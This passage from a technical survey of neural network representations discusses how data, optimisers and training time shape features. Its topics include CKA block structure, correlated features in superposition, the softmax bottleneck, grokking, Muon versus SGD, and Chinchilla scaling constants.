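where the primes refer to the other layer. When the first component has nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is close to (u₁·u′₁)², and the other components hardly matter. Nguyen and colleagues found such a component in the block layers, and removing it nearly eliminated the blocks.

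A few images can produce a component like this. Suppose 1% of images have activation vectors 30 times as long as those of the other images, all in one direction, while the other images vary evenly in 100 directions. The 1% then account for about 90% of the variance. If two layers both have this pattern for the same 1% of images, their CKA is almost exactly 1, even if they represent the other 99% in unrelated ways.

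### A few images with the same background

Two years later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found that something like this had happened. They measured how far each image lay along the first component. Most images were close to zero, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median, and these were the same images throughout a block. They also looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white ones in another that differed only in its random seed. Networks without blocks had no such dominant images.

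When Nguyen and colleagues left the 10% most dominant images out of the layer comparison, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. Removing the most extreme examples along a component always reduces its variance. With a bell-shaped distribution, removing the most extreme 10% would cut the variance by about 38%, and removing 1% by about 8%. The network whose block disappeared after the removal of 1% is therefore the most convincing case.

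They also tested the effect of colour directly by filling a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals. The network with blue dominant images reacted much less to plain white, and the other network showed the opposite pattern. These results are hard to explain by anything other than colour.

All of these tests changed the images used to analyse trained networks. Nguyen and colleagues changed the training images by randomly altering their colours, which made the blocks much weaker. This is the contrast we want, because it changes the colour statistics without changing the network.

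Retraining without the dominant images could mislead. Since some seeds settled on white backgrounds, a network trained without blue ones might form a block around white ones instead. A block would then still appear, even though it came from the data. Altering every image's colours avoids this problem.

### What remains of the capacity explanation

A network's size relative to the dataset still matters, because the dominant images appeared only in networks with large relative capacity. However, a large network need not develop a block. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised layers whose first component explained more than 20% of their variance, the blocks disappeared from networks of the same size, with no loss of accuracy. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of a network, also eliminated them. Smaller batches and pretraining on other data generally weakened them.

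The random seed and the course of training both influenced which colour dominated. The outline of a block was visible after the first pass through the data and changed little after the twentieth, but the dominant images kept changing until much later in the 300 passes. A full explanation of a particular block therefore involves the network's relative size, the backgrounds in the dataset and the training run.

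The discovery also weakens the case that the layers in a block do nearly the same thing, because their high CKA mostly reflected a minority of images. The 2020 study provides better evidence of redundancy, since deleting some of the layers in a block barely reduced accuracy. That test doesn't depend on CKA, so some of the redundancy may be real.

Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on relatively small image datasets, and say that language models need to be studied separately. The similar late layers in language models may have a different cause.

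### When interference helps

The data can also determine how features share dimensions within a layer. Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features can help to reconstruct each other, and they give a condition under which the reconstruction is perfect.

Consider a linear network that compresses n features into m dimensions and expands them again with the same weights. If we measure each feature from its average, the reconstruction of feature i is

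x′ᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ

where the sum is the interference from other features. The best network of this kind projects the data onto its first m principal components. If the features' covariance matrix has rank m or less, the features vary in at most m independent ways, so the projection loses nothing and x′ᵢ = xᵢ. It follows that

interference = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The other features supply exactly the part of feature i that its own direction leaves out.

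For example, two features with equal variance and correlation ρ might share one dimension in the same direction. Each then has a squared length of ½, and the network recovers a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance. This is 50% if the features are uncorrelated, 95% if their correlation is 0.9, and 100% if they always vary together. The shortfall is 1 in every case, so it doesn't measure how much harm the overlap does.

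Weight decay can preserve this kind of overlap even when the network has enough dimensions to remove it. If we give the two perfectly correlated features a second dimension, separate directions need a total squared weight of 2, while the shared direction needs 1. Both solutions reconstruct the features perfectly, so weight decay favours the shared direction. A width sweep would still show overlap beyond m = n, and a researcher could mistake it for a chance collision.

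### Correlations in text

Real text satisfies the rank condition only approximately. To see what happens in that case, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each example recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The words were the features, so the researchers knew both the features and their correlations.

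Months that are close in the calendar occur together more often in the data than distant ones. January, for instance, occurs more often with February and December than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto two dimensions. A linear readout recovered 98% of the variance of the months, although no two of these directions were at right angles. Principal component analysis of the month words in the data, with no network involved, also produced a circle.

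Such an arrangement can help the network reconstruct a word such as "Christmas". Its direction overlaps with that of "December", so the presence of "December" contributes to its reconstruction. When a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel and do not produce a false "Christmas". For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network recovered more than half of the variance in real passages, but almost none when it received the word alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A ReLU with a negative bias suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

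With 800 dimensions, 4,073 words still needed a nonlinear readout, while a linear one was good enough for the 522 most frequent words, by a threshold of 0.5. Words also differed in how much width they needed. As the network widened, the months moved to right angles with one another while the first ten Roman numerals were still in an ordered, overlapping arrangement. An average over all the words would hide this difference, so a width sweep should follow groups of features separately.

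The learned circle's resemblance to the data is good evidence that correlations shaped it, but a circle alone is weak evidence. Networks that learn modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, even when no numbers are correlated in the training data. Prieto and colleagues explain that these networks represent sines and cosines because they are needed for the calculation. Similarly, a network trained to give the direction from one American city to another learned the cities' coordinates. The full network's accuracy was 98%. Keeping only the directions in its representations that encode the coordinates reduced this to 93%, and removing them reduced it to 22%. The map-like arrangement comes from what the task requires, not from superposition or from cities occurring together.

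### The same arrangement from different seeds

As the data explanation predicts, networks with different random seeds agreed more closely on how to arrange their classes when the inputs were correlated, according to the measurements in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each network received groups of inputs, one group per class, and had to identify the group with the largest sum after compressing the inputs into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The table gives the average agreement between seeds for three network sizes:

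| Classes | Dimensions | Uncorrelated | Correlated in pairs | Correlated across all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

To correlate all K classes, the researchers drew a random angle φ for each example and made the inputs for class k active with probability

pₖ = p₀ + A cos(φ + 2πk/K)

Classes with neighbouring numbers are then often active together. The cosine averages to zero over φ, so every class is active equally often overall. It also averages to zero over the classes, so each example has the same expected number of active inputs.

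The similarity affects whether an attack on one network also works on another. The researchers made small changes to inputs that caused one network to misclassify them, then tried the same changes on a second network. With seven classes in two dimensions, these attacks succeeded on the second network 98% of the time when the inputs were correlated across all classes, but 5% of the time when they were uncorrelated.

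When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it placed all the class directions at right angles. A shortage of dimensions therefore caused the overlap between classes, and the correlations determined which classes overlapped.

The same kind of correlation can push features apart or together depending on the task, so the prediction that "the arrangement follows the data" is too vague unless it specifies which effect to expect. In this task, classes correlated in pairs took directions at right angles, which limits confusion between them. In the network trained on Wikipedia, correlated words moved closer together because each could help to reconstruct the other.

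When the researchers made an image classifier compress the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the agreement between seeds was 0.99. But when they started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, which classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, the order of the classes varied randomly between seeds. They suggest that the arrangement depends on which classes are hard for the network to distinguish. If so, statistics of the raw images would be a poor guide to the arrangement in a late layer.

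### Extra computation that came from the labels

Accidental structure in the training targets can also look like an efficient use of limited capacity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues built a toy model to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They noted, however, that its solution might depend less on sparsity than a solution that uses superposition should.

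Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The model converted its inputs into a larger set of numbers using fixed random directions, and a skip connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions were not exactly at right angles, each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. Algebraically, the neurons were learning

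y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of these accidental overlaps. The network could lower its loss by fitting Mx, without computing any additional ReLU functions.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing the size of M while keeping the number of neurons and functions fixed. The advantage disappeared when M was zero. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage also disappeared when a model trained with the mixing continued training without it, and it was largest at a mixing scale of about 0.03. The neurons' directions were concentrated in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues. A solution constructed from M alone reproduced the general pattern of losses but did not match the trained model, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

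Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim followed this up in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the skip connection, which sets M to zero, and confirmed that a network trained with squared error still ignored half of the functions. When they minimised the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well.

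A simplified example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a network can either ignore half of the functions, with an error of 1 on those and none on the others, or share its neurons and make an error of 0.8 on all of them. Ignoring half gives a lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), but sharing gives a lower average fourth power of the error (0.41 versus 0.5). The network had 50 neurons for 100 functions in both experiments, so a shortage of neurons was not enough to make it share them.

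### Controls

To test whether correlations between features cause an arrangement, we can remove the correlations. The simplest method is to shuffle each feature's values across examples independently, which preserves how often each feature occurs. However, this also evens out the number of active features per example. Suppose the features are words from a list, and half the passages contain 50 of them while half contain 150. After shuffling, every passage contains about 100, and the average number of word pairs per passage falls by about 20%. This drop alone could reduce interference, regardless of which words occur together.

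A better method is to find one passage that contains word A but not B and another that contains B but not A, and swap the two words. Many such swaps scramble the correlations between words without changing any word's frequency or any passage's length. If the months still formed a circle in a network retrained on this data, their correlations could not be the cause of the circle.

When we add correlations to artificial data, we have to keep each feature's frequency the same. If two features are each active independently on 10% of examples, and we activate both whenever either is active, their frequency rises to 19%. That alone could change the result, since frequency can affect when generalising features appear. To avoid this, we can draw one value for both features on a fraction c of examples, and draw a separate value for each on the rest. If every draw has a 10% chance of being active,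 each feature is still active on 10% of examples, and the correlation between them is c. We can then increase c in steps to see whether the structure changes gradually.

We can also change which features are correlated and leave everything else the same. In the earlier example, four features in two dimensions can form opposite pairs in three ways. We train ten networks on data where features 1 and 2 never occur together, and neither do 3 and 4. We then train ten more from the same initial weights, on data where 1 and 3 never occur together, and neither do 2 and 4. The pairing should change between the two sets if the data determines it, but networks with the same initial weights should form the same pairs if those weights determine it. If a shortage of dimensions alone determined the pairing, each network in the first set would, by symmetry, have a one in three chance of forming the pairs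 that the data favours. The probability that all ten do so would be 1 in 59,049, because their random initial weights are independent.

Leaving particular examples out of the analysis shows whether a measurement depends on them, while leaving them out of training shows whether the network needed them to develop the structure. In either case, we should compare the result with that of leaving out the same number of randomly chosen examples. When retraining, we should also replace the missing examples with ordinary ones, so that the amount of data doesn't change.

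## Changing training time or the optimiser

We can also keep the network's size and data fixed and change only the training. We get the most direct evidence for the optimisation explanation by writing down weights for the same architecture that solve the task, then showing that training doesn't find them.

### A language that is easy to write down and hard to learn

The last layer of a language model turns a hidden state of D numbers into a score, called a logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Each token has an output vector of D numbers, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. D is usually far smaller than V.

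In 2018, Yang and colleagues described this as a limit on what the model can express. The model's log-probabilities for every token in every context form a table of rank D + 1 or less, so no weights can match a true table of higher rank. In 2024, Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot linked this "softmax bottleneck" to saturation in small language models, whose performance can drop as their output vectors come to point in similar directions. They suspected that unstable training also contributed.

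Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the limit on expressivity is weaker than it looks. Even with a hidden dimension of D = 2, a model can give the most likely next token any probability it needs. Suppose the output vectors are different points on a circle of radius 1, and the hidden state is α times the most likely token's vector. When α is 0, every token has probability 1/V. As α grows, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so some value of α gives the right probability. This argument covers only the most likely token, so real text may still need more dimensions.

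They therefore tested a language in which only the most likely token matters. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. In two dimensions, the hand-built solution would need extreme precision, because with 131,072 symbols the dot product of two neighbouring vectors differs from 1 by about a billionth. But their networks had 576 dimensions, where random output vectors of length 1 are good enough. If the hidden state is 20 times the correct vector, the correct logit is 20 and the others are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 20/√576, or 0.83. The correct symbol then has an unnormalised softmax weight of e²⁰, about 485 million, and the wrong ones have a combined weight of about 185,000, so the loss is about 0.0004. The rest of the network only has to pass the current symbol through to the output.

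Godey and Artzi trained networks with 106 million parameters (not counting the embeddings) for 5,000 steps, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small vocabularies, most learning rates worked. A network with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol correctly, but networks with larger vocabularies drifted to other symbols. At the largest sizes, no network converged properly at any learning rate they tried. Limited capacity can't explain the failure, because a near-perfect solution exists at every vocabulary size.

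The actual cause is less clear. Each network trained on 640,000 sequences, which is 625 per symbol with the smallest vocabulary but only about five with the largest. Godey and Artzi point out that each symbol still occurs about 300 times, but those occurrences are packed into the same few sequences and so into very few training steps. A network might fail for this reason even if its gradients were fine. Keeping the number of sequences per symbol constant would remove this confound. Godey and Artzi call such patterns "unlearnable", but the experiment shows only that the networks did not learn them in 5,000 steps.

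### Gradients that cannot pass through the output layer

The explanation that Godey and Artzi propose starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Let P be the table of predicted probabilities, with one row per context, and N the table of observed frequencies. Apart from a weight for how common each context is, the gradient is P − N. One training step changes the output vectors W by ΔW and the hidden states H by ΔH, so the logits change by

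HΔWᵀ + ΔH(W + ΔW)ᵀ

Each term has rank at most D, so the whole change has rank at most 2D. P − N can have a much higher rank. Suppose there are three tokens and three contexts, each context is always followed by a different token, and the model gives every token a probability of ⅓. The rows of P − N are then (−⅔, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, −⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅓, −⅔), which have rank 2. In general, if each of the V tokens is the only continuation of some context, the rank is at least V − 1. A step through a narrow output layer therefore can't move the logits in exactly the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

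The gradient also has to pass back through W to reach the rest of the network, which reduces it from V numbers per token to D. Godey and Artzi found that the part lost in this step had 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families.

A loss of 95% leaves √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of the gradient's length, and a loss of 99% leaves 14%, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles and their squares add up. Losses this large are not unusual for a layer of this shape. A random D-dimensional subspace keeps about √(D/V) of a vector's length, where V is the vocabulary size. With D = 4,096 and V = 49,152, it keeps 29%, which corresponds to a loss of 96%. With 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, the loss would be 99%. Trained output layers seem to transmit about as much of the gradient as random ones. They could transmit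 more, since fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions captured 70% of the gradient in a Pythia model.

With W fixed, the network could not have followed the lost part of the gradient, because no small change to the hidden state can move the logits in those directions. The gradient that does arrive is correct for the changes that are possible. The obstacle is a shortage of output dimensions, which may slow training without ruling out the solution, so the capacity and optimisation explanations can both be true. A network of the same size could have held the solution, but more dimensions might have made the language learnable with the same training. Godey and Artzi also tried three changes to the training, including a penalty for misaligned updates, but all three slowed convergence. They have not found a procedure that avoids the problem at the same width.

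### Eight models with different output ranks

To see whether the bottleneck matters for real text, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens each. All had the same six-layer body with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They differed only in the output layer, which was a product of two smaller tables that limited its rank to a chosen D between 32 and 4,096. This avoids the usual problem that wider models are also deeper or larger throughout.

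The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with D = 32 after 700 million tokens, 16 times as fast. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 42.0 at rank 32 to 49.1 at rank 256 and 50.8 at rank 4,096, so most of the improvement came between ranks 32 and 256.

We can't tell from these results whether poor gradients or limited expressivity hurt the low-rank models, because changing the rank changes both. A model with rank 32 receives a more compressed gradient than one with rank 4,096, and it also can't represent many of the distributions that the higher-rank model can.

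Two further experiments could help to separate them. First, we could freeze the body of the trained rank-4,096 model and fit a new output layer of rank 32 to it. If the loss stayed well below that of the model trained at rank 32 from the start, we would have constructed a better rank-32 solution for real text than training found, so training would be responsible for the gap. A high loss would be less conclusive, because a different body might suit a low-rank output better. Second, we could use the full output layer for predictions but project the gradient onto 32 dimensions before passing it back. If this slowed training as much as a rank-32 output layer did, compressed gradients would be enough to explain the slowdown.

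### A race between memorising and generalising

The timing of grokking is a second case where knowing which solutions a network has room for isn't enough to predict which one it will learn. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime p, using half of the p(p − 1) possible questions for training and the rest for testing. Small networks learned neither set, medium ones learned both at about the same time, and larger ones memorised the training questions before they generalised.

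One simple explanation based on capacity is that the delay begins once a network has room to memorise the training set. Song and Ye measured capacity with random data, as Morris and colleagues had done, and found 0.785 bits per parameter. With p = 113, there are 6,328 training questions. Each answer takes log₂115, or 6.85 bits, to store, because the vocabulary contains two special tokens as well as the 113 numbers. Memorising all the answers therefore takes about 43,300 bits, so if this explanation is right, the delay should begin at roughly 55,000 parameters.

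Networks with more than enough capacity still generalised without a delay. For p = 107, the same calculation gives 49,000 parameters, but at 137,000 at least one of the ten random seeds showed no delay. At 145,000, every seed showed a delay, though the shortest was a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, so their "onset" comes well before the long delays that made the phenomenon famous.

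They suggest that the outcome depends on which process is faster. They measured how many epochs a network takes to memorise random answers with the same information content, and how many it takes to generalise on the real task. They fitted both times with simple formulas:

memorising ≈ 2.94 e^(15.5f)

generalising ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

Here P is the number of parameters and f is the dataset's information content divided by the network's capacity. For p = 113, the formulas give approximately:

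| Parameters | f | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | 25 | 57 |

A network with barely enough capacity to memorise its training data would need far longer to do so than any of these runs lasted, and by then it would have found the general rule. When a network is large enough to memorise faster than it generalises, there is a delay between memorising the training data and generalising.

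Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at which the two measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the delay began, and predicted it better than capacity alone did. But the delay typically began at a size 32% below the crossing. For p = 113, all ten seeds already had a delay at 138,000 parameters, where the fitted formulas predict none.

That offset may mean little. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout switched on, and switching it off made memorisation look 2 to 14 times faster, especially in narrow networks. The offset also changed with weight decay, from 30% at 1 to 78% at 0.01, although very few primes gave usable data at either setting. The comparison isn't fully independent either, because the time to generalise and the delay come from the same runs.

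A tougher test of the formulas is to predict results outside the data that produced them. As p grows, the range of sizes in which memorisation wins narrows, and the formulas predict that it vanishes at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Beyond that, no network of any size should show a delay in every run. Song and Ye trained networks on larger primes and found five sizes with a consistent delay at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The predicted trend was right, but the predicted boundary was somewhat too low. At p = 199, 30 of the 190 runs still had a delay. With more seeds per size, fewer sizes would have counted as consistent, so the boundary depends partly on the number of seeds.

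Capacity still matters in this account because the time to memorise depends on f, so capacity affects which solution the network reaches first as well as which solutions it can hold. The delay also shows that stopping time matters. If we stop a run after it has memorised the answers but before it generalises, we get a different solution from the one the same network would have reached later. The optimisation explanation allows for this late change, although Song and Ye tracked accuracy and did not examine the networks' internal structure.

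### Two optimisers, one layer

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from those training can reach. Their simplest example is Powerpropagation, which replaces each weight θ with a power of another number φ. If θ = φ² for a positive weight, a small gradient step on φ moves θ by 4θ times what an ordinary step would. For the same gradient, a weight of 0.01 then changes at a hundredth of the speed of a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small and the network ends up sparse. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimiser could scale the steps this way without changing the network. The network could still represent the same functions, but training would favour those that need few large weights.

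*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of optimisers at a fixed network size. Muon is a recent optimiser that has become popular for language models because it trains them quickly. It sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to 1. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, but Muon moves equally far in both.

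Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version, called Spectral GD, in linear networks. From a small initialisation, gradient descent learns one direction at a time, starting with the strongest, so the rank of its solution grows step by step. Spectral GD learns all the directions at once, which is faster, but the network never passes through the simple low-rank solutions.

Their experiment shows the difference this can make. Seven input sources each represented the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and seven outputs each had their own decoder. Each number had to produce the same target vector whichever source it came from. All signals passed through one shared layer of 64 by 64 weights. The network trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output.

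With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the shared layer reached a solution with a rank of about 4, and the network answered correctly even on combinations it had never trained on. With Spectral GD, the layer had a much higher effective rank (the number of directions that carry substantial weight), and the network failed on most new combinations. The layer's size and the data were the same, and both optimisers fitted the training data perfectly, so only the optimiser can account for the difference in structure.

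A small transformer gave a similar result with Muon itself. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, but after training with Muon it did this poorly. Muon did better when Dragutinović and colleagues controlled the order in which the weights learned, but not when they changed the order of the data. This supports their claim that learning everything at once prevents the network from finding the shared rule.

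### Whether Muon learns better or worse features

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained image classifiers and GPT-2 models of up to 354 million parameters with different optimisers. The models trained with Muon were more robust on average to corrupted images and misspelt text, and they matched or beat the others after adaptation to new tasks. Their hidden states also had a higher effective rank. In a vision transformer, the average across layers was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues interpret the higher rank as a sign of richer features, while Dragutinović and colleagues interpreted a high effective rank in their shared layer as a sign of memorisation.

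The two results are compatible because the tests required different things. The combinations of inputs and outputs shared a single rule, and a network that used many directions had missed it. In the transfer tests, researchers trained a new classifier or the whole model on the new task, so having many different features helped. Which optimiser does better on the same test can also depend on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with an added pixel that gave away the answer, then tested them on images without it. Networks trained with SGD relied less on the pixel when it was faint, but those trained with Muon did better when it was bright.

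Differences in training progress may explain some of the advantage that Ruan and colleagues found. They gave each optimiser the same number of epochs or tokens and tuned its learning rate separately, but did not compare the networks at equal loss. A network that has learned more of its original task may transfer better. Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon produces a larger margin between the right answer and the runner-up than Adam at equal loss, but only for a one-layer classifier with idealised features.

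In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) also found higher effective ranks with Muon. They trained three architectures to recognise three-dimensional shapes, and Muon improved the accuracy of all three by two to five percentage points. However, one architecture did no better with Muon on one set of molecules and did worse on another. Stupariu and Manolache don't claim that the higher rank caused the better accuracy.

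Optimisers that use the matrix structure don't always spread information over more directions. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit task in sequence, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from identical starting weights. Shampoo, which also takes account of how weights interact, gave a *lower* effective rank than the other two and forgot the earlier tasks less. The optimiser affected the structure in each of these studies, but the direction of the effect depended on the task and the method.

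Effective ranks from different papers aren't always comparable. Ruan and colleagues calculated effective rank from squared singular values, while Stupariu and Manolache used unsquared ones. For a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1, the first method gives 1.4 and the second gives 1.8.

### Making a fair swap

We can compare the networks at equal loss by saving frequent checkpoints and using the first one at which each network reaches a given training loss. If their losses on new data then differ, we should report the difference as a finding and not try to match those losses too.

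We should choose a learning rate separately for each optimiser, using the same criterion and the same number of candidates. But Jermyn and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change the structure, so we should measure the structure at several learning rates that work almost equally well. If Adam gives between 20 and 60 mixed neurons across these learning rates and Muon gives between 30 and 55, we can't conclude that Muon has a specific effect on the structure.

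Regularisation is the hardest part to match, because the same weight decay has different effects in different optimisers. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a Muon step shrinks the weight matrix by a factor of 1 − ηλ and then adds an update whose largest singular value is η. If the matrix's largest singular value is s, its next value is at most

(1 − ηλ)s + η

This is smaller than s whenever s is above 1/λ. A weight decay of 0.1 therefore eventually keeps every singular value below about 10. In AdamW, roughly the same limit applies to each weight instead. SGD has no fixed limit because its steps depend on the size of the gradient.

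Stupariu and Manolache tuned weight decay separately for each optimiser. This is fair for finding which optimiser performs best, but the regularisation may have changed along with the optimiser. To isolate the optimiser, we can repeat the comparison without weight decay. If the difference in structure disappears, weight decay was probably responsible. We also need to check that both networks represent the same features.

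### What a different solution implies about capacity

If two optimisers produce different structures at the same network size and loss, capacity did not uniquely determine the structure, though it may still have mattered a great deal. For example, if a layer with 50 neurons represents 100 features, the shortfall must be at least 50 with any optimiser. If one optimiser gives a shortfall of 50 and another gives 57, training explains the extra seven and the shortage of neurons explains the other 50.

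Capacity can also determine whether the choice of optimiser matters. Dragutinović and colleagues made their shared layer large enough to memorise every combination in the training data. A layer limited to rank 4 would have ruled out the higher-rank solution that Spectral GD found. Spectral GD might then have found the shared rule, or failed to fit the data. Running both optimisers at several widths would show how much the difference between their solutions depends on spare capacity.

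Even if every optimiser we try gives the same structure, the network may be capable of others. Common optimisers all follow the gradient from similar random starting points, so they may all miss the same solution. In the repeated-symbol language, the hand-built weights show that 576 dimensions are enough for 131,072 symbols, but a researcher who relied on training alone might have concluded that they were too few.

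## Undertrained language models

Developers almost never train a language model until its loss stops falling, so any structure found in one could result from when training stopped. A feature may be missing because the model lacked the capacity for it, or because training ended too soon. Researchers can better judge which is more likely if they know how much of the model's remaining error comes from its size and how much from the amount of training data.

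### The loss formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the final losses of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited data.

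Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α%, but also means using 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β%. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same at every budget because α and β are nearly equal. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their model, Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per parameter.

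Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Its predicted loss depends on whose constants we use:

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss | Best tokens per parameter at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 41 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 28 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 23 |

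The corrected constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which adds 0.06 to the data term in our example, and that the fitting program had stopped before it converged. At Chinchilla's much larger budget, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants agree with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, which supported about 20.

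With the printed constants, limited data accounts for 60% of our model's loss above E, but with the corrected constants, limited data and limited model size each account for half.

### Why compute-optimal training stops early

With the corrected constants, doubling the number of tokens would lower our model's loss by 0.080, and doubling the number of parameters would lower it by 0.077. Either change doubles the training compute. The compute-optimal split is the point where both are equally good uses of additional compute, and more data still helps a lot there. Ten times as many tokens would lower the loss by 0.20 with the same number of parameters.

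A compute-optimal model is therefore undertrained, in the sense that more fresh data would substantially lower its loss. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves it for models trained on fewer than about 20 tokens per parameter, such as GPT-3 and Gopher, which had one or two. It calls models with far more than 20 overtrained. Developers overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheaper to run than larger ones.

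The formula is least reliable at the extremes. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted widened.

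### Two senses of a full model

People sometimes call a model full because its training text contains more information than it could store, or because more text would no longer lower its loss. Our example is full only in the first sense.

A loss of 2.53 corresponds to 3.65 bits per token, so the 20 billion tokens contain about 73 billion bits that the model cannot predict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues measured with random strings, the model could store 3.6 billion bits, about a twentieth of that amount.

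This estimate is very rough. It applies the storage figure to a model 50 times larger than any in the random-string measurements, and to text used once in training instead of hundreds of times. It also assumes that the text contains no duplicates, and it uses the model's own loss to measure information. A perfect predictor would need only E, or 2.6 bits per token. The ratio would still be far above 1, at about 15 with that figure, or 73 if the model stored only one bit per parameter.

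More data can still help because a model doesn't have to store a text to learn from it. A rule of grammar takes few bits to store and improves predictions across many texts. When Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of text, the models at first memorised more about particular sequences, then less as they learned more general patterns.

The comparison shows how much information was available during training, not how much of it the model kept, so we also can't conclude from it that the model's weights hold as much as they can.

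### Stored facts depend on repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models store by training them on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other randomly chosen attributes, together worth 47.6 bits. Choosing ten million names from 160 million possible ones adds about four bits per person, so a dataset of ten million people contains about 516 million bits. To estimate how many of these bits a model had learned, they used only its loss on the names and attributes, since the connecting words carry no facts.

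When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so a dataset about ten million people needed about 290 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models with the same architecture stored about 1 bit per parameter.

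The wording can differ between these exposures. Models stored about as much when every exposure used new wording as when they trained on one fixed biography 1,000 times. A single pass through a large dataset can therefore include many exposures to one fact and very few to another.

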